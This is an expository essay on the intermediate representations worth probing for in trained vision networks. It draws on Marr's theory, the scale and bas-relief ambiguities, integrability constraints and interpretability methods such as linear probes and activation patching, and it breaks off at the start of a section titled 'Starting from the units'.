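# Which Intermediate Representations to Look for in Trained Vision Networks

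## Recovering a scene from an image, and looking inside a trained network

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, each recording how much light reached one small part of a sensor. Vision, in an animal or a machine, uses measurements like these to infer how far away surfaces are, which way they face, what they are made of and where the light comes from. This is an inverse problem because it reverses the physical process by which a scene produces an image. In the early decades of computer vision, programmers wrote out the steps by hand. Most current systems are neural networks, which develop their internal steps during training without anyone designing them.

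Such a network computes a very large number of quantities between its input pixels and its final answer. Each of these is an *intermediate representation*. Some may match quantities that the theory of vision describes, such as the distance to a surface or the outline of an object, and others may match nothing that has a name. Telling them apart requires some of that theory and methods for examining the inside of a network.

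### What a camera records and what drops out

The simplest camera is a dark box with a pinhole in one side. A single ray from each visible point of the scene passes through the hole and reaches the back wall, where an upside-down image forms. To describe where a point lands, put the pinhole at the origin, let X run to the right, Y down and Z forward into the scene, and imagine the image plane at a distance f in front of the hole, which avoids the inversion. The distance f is the focal length. A scene point at (X, Y, Z) then appears in the image at

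x = fX/Z,  y = fY/Z.

*Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a textbook chapter, derives this from two similar triangles. One has height Y and base Z, and the other has height y and base f, so y/f = Y/Z. *Cameras*, from an older textbook by Forsyth and Ponce, derives the same equations from the fact that the point, its image and the pinhole lie on a straight line.

Dividing by Z makes distant things look small, but it also means that depth can't be recovered from an image point alone. With f at 50 mm, a point 1 m to the right of the camera's axis and 10 m away and a point 2 m to the right and 20 m away both land 5 mm from the centre of the image. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same positive number doesn't change the image point, because the number cancels, so all the points along one ray through the pinhole share one image point. Vision researchers call it an *ambiguity* when different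 scenes produce the same image in this way.

If Z is known, then X = xZ/f, and likewise for Y. One extra number per pixel is therefore enough to place every visible point in space, provided that f is known. A *depth map* holds that number, the distance from the camera to the visible surface at each image point. "Distance" can mean either Z, which is measured along the camera's axis and is what depth sensors output, or the length of the ray from the camera to the point, which is greater for any point off that axis. For example, a point 3 m to the right and 4 m ahead has a depth of 4 m and a ray length of 5 m.

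A second quantity is the *surface normal*, the direction a surface faces at a point. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT in the 1970s, represented it with two numbers in *Representing Visual Information* (1977), since a direction has only two degrees of freedom. He rescaled the unit vector to (p, q, 1), kept the pair (p, q), and drew it as a short needle on the image. The needle has zero length where a patch of surface directly faces the viewer. It lengthens as the patch tilts away and points in the direction of the tilt.

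Depth and orientation constrain each other. The slope of the depth map gives a surface's orientation, and adding up slopes across the surface recovers its depth if the depth at one point is known. The sum has to stop wherever one surface ends and another begins behind it, because depth jumps there. Marr saw that this makes such edges special, because a gap in the contour around an object lets the sum continue into the background and join the two.

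The remaining quantity, *albedo*, is a property of the material. It is the fraction of light that a surface reflects, regardless of how it is lit. According to Marr, the pattern of brightness in an image depends mainly on the light source, the reflectance of the surfaces, their shape, and the position of the viewer. A pixel stores only the combined result, so a sheet of paper that reflects 80 per cent of a dim light can appear as bright as one that reflects 40 per cent of a light twice as strong.

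### Marr's levels and his three representations

Marr's larger aim was to say what counts as an explanation of a system that processes information. The 1977 essay distinguished two levels. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), distinguished three and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level of David Marr's three, which he called computational theory, covers what a device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The second level is representation and algorithm. The register might use Arabic numerals and add from the right, carrying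 when a sum passes nine. The third level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register on quite different hardware.

The shoppers' rules are examples of *constraints*. In vision, a constraint is either a relation that any correct recovery of a scene must satisfy, such as the one between depth and slope, or an assumption that narrows the possible scenes, such as the assumption that surfaces are mostly smooth. Marr thought the top level mattered most, and compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

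He also gave "representation" a narrower meaning than in everyday use: a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit, along with rules for applying it. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic notation makes it easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten, and binary does the same for powers of two. Information that a scheme leaves implicit may be hard to recover. An image likewise contains evidence for depth, but its pixels make only brightness explicit.

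Marr proposed a sequence of three representations for vision, after the image itself. The first, the *primal sketch*, makes explicit the brightness changes in the image and their arrangement: edge segments, blobs, line endings, and groupings of these. It still describes a flat picture. For a photograph of a mug on a table, it would include the mug's outline, the edge of its shadow, and the pattern printed on its side, without identifying which is which.

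The next representation, the *2.5D sketch*, describes the rough distance of visible surfaces from the viewer, their orientation at each point, and the contours where either changes abruptly. The mug's rim is now separate from the table behind it, and the printed pattern lies flat on a curved surface. The sketch is called 2.5D because it includes depth, but only for surfaces in view and in coordinates centred on the viewer. Marr based his argument for it on the available sources of information. Stereo vision and motion mostly yield changes in depth, shading and texture yield orientation, and one object hiding part of another yields a jump in depth. All of these sources concern points on surfaces, and none requires knowing what the object is, so combining their results in one representation seemed the natural next step.

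Every entry in the 2.5D sketch changes, however, when the viewer walks round the table, and the sketch does not mark out parts such as a handle or an arm. The last stage, the *3D model*, therefore describes shape in coordinates attached to the object, as a hierarchy of parts arranged along axes. The mug, for example, is a cylinder with a loop joined to one side. A 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington had persuaded Marr that vision could deliver shape without recognition. Some of her patients with damage to the left parietal lobe could not name an object or state its use, but could show that they understood its shape, even when they saw it from an odd angle.

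All this was a theory of human vision and a plan for programs. Training does not force a neural network to work this way.

### The networks and their training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from a target.

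In a *convolutional network*, each unit takes its input from a small window of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position. A 3 by 3 window with negative weights in the left column and positive weights in the right gives a high value at vertical edges where the image goes from dark on the left to light on the right. Later layers combine these outputs over increasingly large regions.

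In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this built-in structure. Their *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches, 16 pixels on a side in the standard version, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, 1,024 numbers long in the "Large" model, and the network adds a learned vector for the patch's position to produce a *patch token*. An extra *class token* represents the whole image.

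The layers then alternate between two operations. In attention, the network scores how well each token matches every other, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix information from all the tokens. Several of these attention "heads" run in parallel. In the other operation, a small network processes each token separately. Each operation adds its result to the token rather than replacing it, so a researcher can follow one patch of the image from layer to layer. Before training, the position vectors contain no information about where patches lie in two dimensions, and the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from data.

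A network's architecture and its training target both affect what it ends up computing. Four kinds of target recur in the evidence. The oldest is *classification*, where the network has to produce the right label for an image, such as "teapot". Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on datasets ranging from 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes to 303 million images in 18,000 classes. The loss depends only on the label, not on distance or shape.

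*Self-distillation* uses no labels. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" on a different crop of the same picture. The teacher is not trained directly; its weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The training procedure also blanks out some patches in the student's input, and a second part of the loss trains the student to match the teacher's output at those patches. The training set held 142 million images, which an automatic pipeline picked from the web for their similarity to existing curated collections.

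He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, chose a more literal target, the missing pixels. Their method, MAE, hides 75 per cent of the patches at random, leaving 49 out of 196. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a small decoder fills in the rest. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. MAE hides so many patches because images are repetitive, and a network could fill small gaps from neighbouring patches without learning much about the objects in the picture. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

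The fourth target is the geometry of the scene. *DUSt3R* (2023) takes a pair of photographs, without any information about the cameras, and produces a *point map* for each, which gives three spatial coordinates for every pixel. Both maps use the first camera's coordinate frame. *D²USt3R* (2025), which extends the method to moving scenes, summarizes the training. The true points are computed from a measured depth map by inverting the projection equation, then converted to the first camera's frame. The loss is the distance between the predicted and true points.

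*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from two images to hundreds. A DINO encoder, from the same family as DINOv2, turns each image into patch tokens, so VGGT is not fully independent of self-distillation. The main network alternates 24 layers of attention within each image with 24 across all images. It outputs a depth map and a point map per image, features for tracking points between images, and nine numbers per camera (four for rotation, three for position and two for field of view). These outputs overlap, because the depth map and camera together determine the point map. Among newer models, *VGGT-Ω* (2026) outputs only cameras and depth maps, though training still supervises the other quantities, and *Depth Anything 3* (2025) predicts a depth and a ray for each pixel.

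Finding depth in these last models means something different from finding it in the other three families. A network that has to output a depth map will contain depth somewhere near its last layer, whereas nothing in the training loss of a classifier, DINOv2 or MAE requires it.

### Tools for looking inside

The most common tool is the *probe*, a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from the activations of a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change. Suppose that 1,000 photographs come with laser-measured depth. A *linear probe* trained on them predicts the depth of each patch as a weighted sum of the numbers in that patch's token, and the researcher then checks its predictions on new photographs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted linear probes for class labels by least squares. Kaiming He and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning, which continues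 training the network. Because fine-tuning changes the network's own weights, it is a poor guide to what the network computed beforehand.

A *nonlinear probe* has one or more hidden layers of its own. It can detect a quantity that no weighted sum would find, such as one that depends on whether two activations have the same sign. But the probe may be doing part of the computation itself, so a linear probe comes closer to testing whether the network has made the quantity explicit, in Marr's terms.

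Either kind of probe needs a baseline, and a common one is the same probe applied to a network of the same design with random weights. That network's activations still carry a good deal of information about the image, and a probe can use it to predict depth partly from position, because the ground at the bottom of a photograph is usually closer than whatever is at the top. If a probe explains 40 per cent of the variation in depth with random weights and 85 per cent with trained ones, only the difference of 45 percentage points is due to training.

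Probes read activations without changing the network. In a *causal intervention*, the researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. The crudest version is *ablation*, which sets the output of a unit or attention head to zero or to its average value. If ablating one head doubles the error at the edges of objects but not on flat walls, that head contributes to the network's predictions at edges.

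*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, a researcher might run the network on two pictures that differ only in whether a cup is near or far, then copy the cup's tokens at layer 12 from the "near" run into the "far" run. If the predicted depth of the cup drops, those tokens carried information about its distance that later layers use.

*Attention knockout* sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that no information passes directly from one group of tokens to another, while the rest of the network runs as usual. In a model that takes two views of a room, a researcher could block attention between the two images in a single layer and see whether the estimate of the second camera's position gets worse.

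A *circuit* is a set of units, together with the weights between them, that computes an identifiable feature. Researchers trace a circuit by examining the weights. For example, a unit that responds to the top-left corners of boxes might have large positive weights from a horizontal-edge unit just to the right of the corner and a vertical-edge unit just below it. Those weights would explain how the network builds corners out of edges.

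Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network meant to address this problem. It approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, using a loss that penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many entries at once. A token of 1,024 numbers might become a list of 16,000, of which about 30 are nonzero. The researcher then collects the image patches on which a given entry is most active and may find, for example, that they all lie along the outlines of objects.

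## What an image leaves undetermined and what this predicts

Researchers must choose which quantity to train a probe on, and a network's thousands of activations per patch give little guidance. The geometry of images helps because it lets us work out which scenes could have produced the same picture, and so which properties all those scenes share and which vary among them.

### Scale

A person 1.8 m tall who stands 9 m from a camera with a 50 mm focal length forms an image 10 mm high, since 50 × 1.8 / 9 = 10. A doll 0.18 m tall at 0.9 m forms an image of the same height. The surroundings don't show which one it is, because they could be a doll's house. Shrinking a whole scene and its distance from the camera by the same factor leaves every image point in place. It also preserves angles, surface normals and the ratios between distances, so this ambiguity affects only lengths in metres.

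An unknown focal length adds to the ambiguity. The same person at 18 m, photographed with a 100 mm lens, is again 10 mm high in the image. The match is exact for a flat object, but a scene with some depth partly reveals the focal length, because the relative sizes of near and far things change as the camera moves back.

All this assumes a pinhole camera. A real lens brings only one distance into sharp focus, and the amount of blur at other distances depends on the actual distances involved, so *DfD-GS* (2026) uses blur as a physical cue to depth in metres. It attributes the absolute depths that other single-image methods produce largely to *priors*, which are assumptions about which scenes are more likely, in this case learned from data.

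Current models do go wrong mostly on scale. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that estimate depth in metres from one photograph, seven of them both with and without the camera's true parameters, on 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes. They counted a picture as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The best of the 18 runs failed on 7.7 per cent of pictures. Of all the failures, 78.8 per cent got the scene's structure right and only the scale wrong, and multiplying the whole depth map by the best single number corrected 98.3 per cent. These figures describe outputs, though, and some of the models treat scale separately by design. MoGe-2, for instance, predicts the shape of the scene apart from its metric scale.

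### Relief, paint and light

Marble figures that rise only 5 cm from their background can look fully rounded from the front. *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* (Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, 1999) explains why, and shows that the same ambiguity affects any object under three assumptions. The surface is matte, so its brightness depends on its albedo and its angle to the light but not on the viewer's position. The light is distant, so it arrives from the same direction everywhere. The view is orthographic, with parallel lines of sight, which is nearly true when an object's depth is small compared with its distance from the camera.

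Let f(x, y) now stand for the height of the surface towards the viewer at image position (x, y), instead of the focal length. The *generalized bas-relief transformation* replaces this surface with

f′(x, y) = λf(x, y) + μx + νy.

The number λ flattens or stretches the relief, and μ and ν add a slanted plane to it. For any values of the three with λ above zero, repainting the surface and moving the light in the right way will reproduce the original image exactly.

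The proof takes a few lines. The brightness of a matte surface is the dot product b·s, where b is the unit surface normal multiplied by the albedo, and s points towards the light with a length equal to the light's strength. The transformation multiplies each surface point (x, y, f) by the matrix

G = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; μ ν λ],

with semicolons separating the rows. Let the light change in the same way, s′ = Gs. Normals have to stay perpendicular to the surface, so they change by the inverse transpose, b′ = G⁻ᵀb. Then b′·s′ = bᵀG⁻¹Gs = b·s, and the brightness is what it was before.

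For example, a plane that rises 0.5 units for every unit to the right has b = (−0.5, 0, 1). With a light to the left at s = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), its brightness is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Flattening the plane with λ = 0.5 and no added slant changes the scaled normal to b′ = (−0.5, 0, 2), which is correct for a slope of 0.25. The light becomes s′ = (−0.6, 0, 0.4), which is weaker and strikes from 56 degrees off the line of sight instead of 37. The brightness is still 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1.

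The length of b, which represents albedo, has gone from 1.12 to 2.06. A real albedo can't exceed one, but the units here are arbitrary because a stronger lamp can compensate for uniformly darker paint. Only differences in the change across the surface matter. A patch that faces the viewer directly goes from 1 to 2, so the sloping patch becomes about 8 per cent darker relative to it. Moderate flattening therefore requires only a slight change in relative albedo. Even without adjusting the albedo, Belhumeur and colleagues found that frontal views of heads rendered with λ between 0.5 and 1.5 gave few clues to the true shape. At λ = 0.1, the shading can reveal the flatness.

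Shadows don't help either, because G turns a straight light ray that grazes the nose and lands on the cheek into another straight ray that grazes the new nose and lands on the new cheek. A small turn of the head doesn't help, because in an orthographic view, slowly turning an object about a vertical axis moves each image point sideways at a speed proportional to its height in the relief, so half the relief turning twice as fast gives the same motion. In the conference version of *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille matched a head turned by 5 degrees with a flattened one turned by 7 and a stretched one turned by 3.5. The theory leaves out glossy highlights and light bouncing between surfaces, which do depend on the true relief.

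In *On the well-posedness of uncalibrated photometric stereo under general lighting*, Brahimi, Quéau and colleagues (2019) studied the recovery of shape from several pictures taken from the same viewpoint under different, unknown lighting. With a single distant light per picture, perspective removes the bas-relief ambiguity. With more general lighting, which they approximate by an ambient term plus a directional one, even an orthographic view leaves only a choice between a surface and its inversion. The full ambiguity therefore remains only in the limiting case of an orthographic view and a single distant light per picture, though views of distant objects are close to orthographic. The proofs also need several pictures, whereas a single ordinary photograph provides one brightness per pixel to determine two unknown slopes and an unknown albedo.

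### Bumps and dents

Setting λ = −1 turns every bump into a dent. In the example above, the slope reverses, the light moves from the left to the right, and the brightness is still 1.1. The albedo doesn't change, which makes this flip harder to exclude than flattening. Belhumeur and colleagues proved that knowing the albedo, or that all the lights are equally strong, narrows the bas-relief family to this one pair. Cast shadows can distinguish the two, since a bump casts a shadow on its surroundings and a dent doesn't.

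Small patches are even more ambiguous. *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading* (Kunsberg and Zucker, 2013) showed that part of a sphere and part of a saddle can have the same *shading flow*, the pattern of directions along which brightness stays constant, when lit from suitably different directions. A patch can have up to four interpretations: a dome, a bowl and two kinds of saddle.

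Assuming that the same light falls on the whole scene reduces the number of possible interpretations. *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (Han, Zickler and Nishino, 2024) describes a picture of four round features, each of which can look like a bump or a dent when the other three are covered. If people interpreted each feature independently, 16 combinations would be possible. People who see the whole picture report only two, because they assume the same light falls on all four features, so seeing any one as a bump or a dent determines how they see the rest.

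### What all the possible scenes share

If a quantity has the same value in every scene that could have produced an image, a network could get it right every time. The formulas above show which quantities meet this condition.

| Quantity | Whole scene scaled | Relief flattened | Plane added | Bumps and dents exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in metres | changes | changes | changes | changes |
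| Surface normal | same | changes | changes | tilt reverses |
| Albedo | same | changes | changes | same |
| Ratio of two depth differences | same | same | changes | same |
| Depth order of two separated points | same | same | can change | reverses |
| Which side of an occluding edge is nearer | same | same | same | reverses |
| Where depth jumps | same | same | same | same |
| Saddle, as opposed to dome or bowl | same | same | same | same |

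Adding a plane to a surface can reverse the depth order of two distant points, but it preserves the order of neighboring points on either side of an occluding edge. Suppose two points four units apart have heights of 2 and 3. Adding a plane that falls by 0.5 per unit lowers the second point to 1 and reverses their order. Points on either side of an occluding edge are so close together in the image that the plane shifts both by nearly the same amount, so the nearer one stays nearer. The last row holds for whole surfaces seen under many lights, but a small patch in one picture may not contain enough information to decide it, as Kunsberg and Zucker's sphere and saddle show.

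Networks should therefore be more likely to represent where depth changes abruptly, and which side is in front, than distance in metres. This may not hold for every network, because training for depth in metres rewards a network for estimating metres even from weak evidence, and a classifier may not need depth order. One test is to train probes for both on photographs of one setting, such as streets, and apply them to another, such as tabletops. The probe for depth order should keep working where the probe for metres fails.

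*Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025) compares people's judgements of absolute depth in indoor photographs with networks' estimates, and splits the errors into depth compression, scaling, shear, shift and a remainder. The scaling and shear have the same form as λ and the added plane. Indoor photographs don't meet the assumptions of the bas-relief proof, so this resemblance doesn't show that the proof explains the errors. But it suggests that the error left after fitting the best scaling and plane is a better score for a depth probe than raw error.

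*Critical contours* are a less obvious candidate. Ernst Mach noted in 1866 that many curved surfaces can produce the same pattern of light. According to Zucker (2020), in *On Qualitative Shape Inferences*, viewers of the same picture agree about the bumps, ridges and valleys but disagree measurably about slopes and depths. He therefore proposes looking for image features that indicate the same shape under any lighting, rather than for one correct surface.

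In *Critical Contours*, Kunsberg and Zucker (2017) found such a feature by treating the image as a landscape in which brightness is height. Paths of steepest ascent link the low points, saddle points and peaks of this landscape and divide it into regions. Some of these paths run along sharp ridges or troughs, where brightness curves strongly across the path but changes only moderately along it. A critical contour is such a path where the curvature across it exceeds a large threshold K.

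Such a contour barely moves when the light changes. Kunsberg and Zucker assume that brightness depends only on the surface normal and can't change too abruptly as the normal turns, so a very sharp ridge in brightness must come from a surface whose normal turns quickly. Changing the light adds something like a gentle tilt to the brightness, which hardly moves a sharp ridge. For the curve ax², adding a tilt of gx moves the turning point by g/(2a). With g = 1, that is half a unit when a = 1 and a hundredth of a unit when a = 50.

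The main theorem generalizes this. For any other lighting or material in the permitted class, and any tolerance, there is a K large enough that the new image has a dividing path within that tolerance of the old contour. One permitted "image" is a map of how far each part of the surface slants away from the viewer, so the contour also marks a boundary in the shape itself, such as the edge of a bump. The contours constrain the surface, but different surfaces can fill the gaps between them.

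The theorem doesn't give a value of K for real photographs, and its assumptions rule out painted stripes, texture and cast shadows, all of which can produce sharp ridges of brightness unrelated to shape. But it yields a prediction that differs from what edge detection alone would predict. Across renderings of one smooth object under a dozen lights, the activations that mark critical contours should stay in place, while those that follow the shading elsewhere should move.

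### Rules that tie quantities together

Some predictions concern pairs of quantities. Let p be the slope of a surface in the x direction and q its slope in the y direction. These are, up to sign, the two numbers that Marr drew as needles. If both come from one smooth surface, then

∂p/∂y = ∂q/∂x,

because each side is the same second derivative of height, taken in a different order. This is *integrability*. It amounts to saying that a walk round a closed loop must end at the height where it began.

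If instead p = y and q = −x, consider a walk round the square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back. The height changes by 0, −1, −1 and 0 along the four sides, so the walk ends two units below its start, as on an impossible staircase. Each needle is a valid orientation, but no surface fits them all. Han and colleagues apply the rule by adding up the slopes round every 2 by 2 block of pixels and penalising any nonzero total.

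In a set of pictures under unknown distant lights, any invertible 3 by 3 matrix, not only G, leaves b·s unchanged as long as the normals and lights change together, so nine numbers are free. Belhumeur and colleagues showed that integrability, the requirement that the normals belong to a real surface, leaves only the three-number bas-relief family, apart from an overall exchange between light strength and albedo.

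The rule does not hold at occluding edges, where depth jumps, so a fair test of a network has to leave them out. For a perspective photograph, the rule applies to the slopes of the logarithm of depth. Brahimi and colleagues obtain these by dividing p and q by f − up − vq, where f is the focal length and (u, v) is the position in the image. Without this conversion, inconsistencies introduced by the camera model could be mistaken for the network's own.

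Depth and normals also have to agree, since one determines the other, but networks don't achieve this automatically. *GeoNet++* (2020) describes a test that converts a network's predicted depth map into normals and compares them with the normals the network predicts directly. The two sets of normals matched less closely in a plain convolutional network than in one whose design linked the two outputs. *Taskology* (2020), which describes training depth and normal networks together with a penalty for disagreement, reports that consistency improves correctness but doesn't guarantee it. Consistency can't guarantee correctness because every surface in the bas-relief family has matching depth and normals, and at most one of them is the true surface.

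This makes a network's mistakes more informative than its successes. Accurate depth and normal probes will agree simply because both match the scene. But if the network represents a single surface and the depth probe makes a vase 20 per cent too shallow, the normal probe should make its slopes too gentle by about the same amount. Unrelated errors would suggest that the network estimates depth and normals separately. People's errors are linked in this way. Belhumeur and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenderink, Van Doorn and Christou in which subjects judged the surface orientation at about 300 points on pictures of sculptures. Every subject's judgements satisfied integrability, meaning they were consistent with a single surface, and the overall shape was right, but the subjects consistently misjudged the relief and slant.

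For networks that take several views, the counterpart of integrability is the epipolar constraint, which limits where a point in one view can appear in another.

### Where a prior has to decide

If many scenes fit an image and a network outputs one of them, something besides the image determines which one. *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading* (Barron and Malik, 2015) borrows an illustration from Adelson and Pentland, in which a workshop has to reproduce a picture of a bent sheet with a dark stroke of paint across it. A painter could paint the whole picture on a flat canvas, a sculptor could bend metal until its shading matched, or a lighting designer could project the picture. The workshop picks the combination of painting, bending and lighting that takes the least work. Barron and Malik's program does the same by assigning explicit penalties, which are lower for smooth surfaces,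 natural lighting, and paint that has few colours and changes rarely but sharply.

A trained network has no such list, and its preferences depend on its training data. Xiangli, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!* In a tourist photograph, MoGe-2 gave the people in front of the Arc a plausible height but estimated the monument's width as 18.8 m, when it is 44.8 m. No single correction could fix this, because the foreground was right and the background wrong. Xiangli and colleagues attribute the error to the measured scenes available for training, which come mainly from laser scanners on cars and short-range scanners in rooms. They worked out the scale of internet photographs from geotagged images and that of stereo video from the known spacing of the cameras, then trained the same network further on both. Its estimate rose to 43.4 m. Since the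 architecture hadn't changed, the data must account for most of the underestimate.

A model should rely more on its prior when an image contains fewer cues. Jiang and colleagues point out that a photograph of a blank wall could have been taken from 1 m away or 5 m away. For one of their datasets, a robot arm filmed a table along the same path twice, with objects on it and without, which is close to a controlled comparison. The objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. The natural explanation is that the models used the objects' familiar sizes, but the objects also added texture and geometry, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

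The classic prior for telling bumps from dents is that light comes from above. People do have this prior, but it is loose. *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* reports a preferred direction within a few degrees of overhead, with a spread of about 69 degrees at half its height. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, found that subjects assumed light from the upper left when judging shape but from almost directly above when judging how light a surface was. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found that a lamp near the viewer can shift the assumption even when its light doesn't reach the picture. If people's lighting assumption varies with the task and the room, there is little reason to expect a network to have a single fixed preferred direction,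 and its lighting preferences need to be tested separately.

A prior is also hard to find with a probe, because a probe learns from differences between images and a default that is the same for every image produces none. The prior may exist only in the weights, as a tendency to resolve ambiguous cases one way. Behavioural tests give better evidence, by showing the network a picture that fits two scenes equally well and recording which scene its output matches. A probe could, however, read the network's estimate of the light in a particular photograph, since that estimate varies from picture to picture.

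A network doesn't have to choose one interpretation, either. Marr's principle of least commitment was to avoid doing anything that may have to be undone later, and Han and colleagues built a small model in that spirit. It starts from random noise and refines it into surface normals. On ambiguous pictures, it produces the convex shape on some runs and the concave one on others, depending on the starting noise. Three larger models, Marigold, Wonder3D and Depth Anything, mostly produced only one of the shapes. But the small model produced both partly because Han and colleagues had included a convex and a concave version of every training patch that contained no background.

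### One constraint, several algorithms

Marr's cash register could add in Arabic numerals or in some other way and still produce the right bill. There is at least as much freedom in how to recover shape from shading. Every method has to satisfy the same relation between brightness, surface normals and light, but the intermediate quantities differ a good deal from one method to another.

Berthold Horn's original algorithm, as Kunsberg and Zucker describe it, started from a curve where the surface orientation was already known and worked outwards along separate paths, solving a differential equation on each. For a surface of uniform albedo, it needed the direction of the light in advance. Later methods adjusted the whole surface at once to reduce a total error. Kunsberg and Zucker propose to list the surfaces that could explain each small patch under any light, choose a set that fits together,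 and only then infer the light. Barron and Malik search for depth and light together, and attribute the remaining brightness to albedo. In Han and colleagues' model, each patch gives an estimate of the light direction, the model adopts the most common estimate, and the patches whose estimates differ from it switch from convex to concave.

A researcher who looked for a light direction in the early layers and found none would have evidence against something like Horn's method, but not against Kunsberg and Zucker's. Similarly, failing to find a check for integrability would count against some methods but not others. Han and colleagues enforce integrability with a penalty. Barron and Malik don't need to, because their program computes the normals from a depth map, which guarantees that they belong to a surface. No component of such a system checks integrability, so ablating units would not reveal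 one.

A network might also satisfy a constraint without using it. If all its training examples were real surfaces, a network that mostly recalls familiar shapes will produce nearly integrable normals, because the normals of those shapes are integrable. Testing the network on unfamiliar shapes can show whether it uses the constraint. Given a crumpled form unlike anything in its training data, a network that has learned the relation between shading and slope should still produce a possible surface, even if it gets the relief wrong. There is no reason to expect this from a network that relies on recall.

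## Searching from a theory or from the network's own features

The geometry of images gives researchers a list of quantities to look for, such as the places where depth jumps, but they disagree about whether to start from such a list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of explaining a network's internal workings. Researchers can start with a quantity, such as depth, and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it, or they can split the network into parts and then work out what each part does.

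### Starting from the problem

Marr's preference for theory came from disappointment with his own early work. He had proposed a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells learns more than 200 patterns. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* he wrote that even if the theory was right, it would not help anyone program a mechanical arm. He made the same complaint about the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding one would not explain why the brain has it or how the brain builds it from earlier cells. He judged understanding by whether you could write the program, and the physiologists who had found neurons that respond to hands could not program a hand detector.

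Part of this complaint no longer applies, because a researcher who studies an artificial network has every weight and can often trace how one unit is built from others. The "why" is harder to determine from the weights.

Theory also helps researchers avoid misnaming a unit. *Vision* (Marr, 1982) describes retinal cells that respond to light in a small disc and are inhibited by light in the ring around it, which people called blob detectors. But these cells also respond to lines, edges and pairs of blobs, so their output is a measurement that doesn't by itself establish that there is a blob. Similarly, a unit that is active at the outlines of objects in a thousand photographs may respond to jumps in depth, or to any sharp change in brightness. Researchers can distinguish the two by showing the network a painted stripe on a flat wall, where brightness changes but depth doesn't. They would only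 think of this test if they knew that brightness can change for several reasons.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, make the more moderate argument that Marr's three levels constrain each other. An account of the problem narrows the range of algorithms worth looking for, and knowledge of the hardware rules some out. If accounts at different levels conflict, something needs more investigation. For example, Horn's method for shape from shading works outwards from a known curve. In a vision transformer with 24 layers, a version that advanced one pixel per layer could not cross an image 224 pixels wide, but one that advanced a whole patch per layer would need only 13 steps.

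All this assumes that we know which problem the system solves. Marr thought the purpose of vision was to find out what is where, but Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, doubts this. He argues that a complete list of the position, orientation and reflectance of every bit of surface would be as uninformative about the objects in a scene as the original pixels, and wouldn't help someone find an object to swat a fly with. He thinks vision extracts what a particular animal can do with the things around it. He also observes that the working computer vision systems of his day recognised objects without first reconstructing the scene.

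Reconstruction has worked much better since then in networks such as DUSt3R and VGGT, but only because they are trained to do it. I think a modified form of Edelman's objection still applies to a classifier or DINOv2. These networks are trained to produce a label or match a teacher, so Marr's own advice to study the problem gives us a reason to look for depth only if depth helps with that task. The theory of scene recovery therefore gives us a hypothesis about what such a network represents, but doesn't establish what it must represent.

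Edelman distinguishes between how vision can be done and how a given system does it, and argues that when studying the latter, findings about the mechanism should be allowed to change the theory. Marr came close to conceding this. In an imaginary conversation at the end of his book, an objector suggests that neurons might be unable to implement the best theory of a task and might run a "poor man's version" instead. Marr agreed, and thought this had probably happened with shape from shading, where human ability is very limited. He still considered Horn's full analysis indispensable for discovering the simpler version. That seems right, because the full theory shows where a shortcut must fail. For example, the rule "brighter means facing the viewer" works when the light is behind the camera but fails when it comes from the side.

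### Starting from the units

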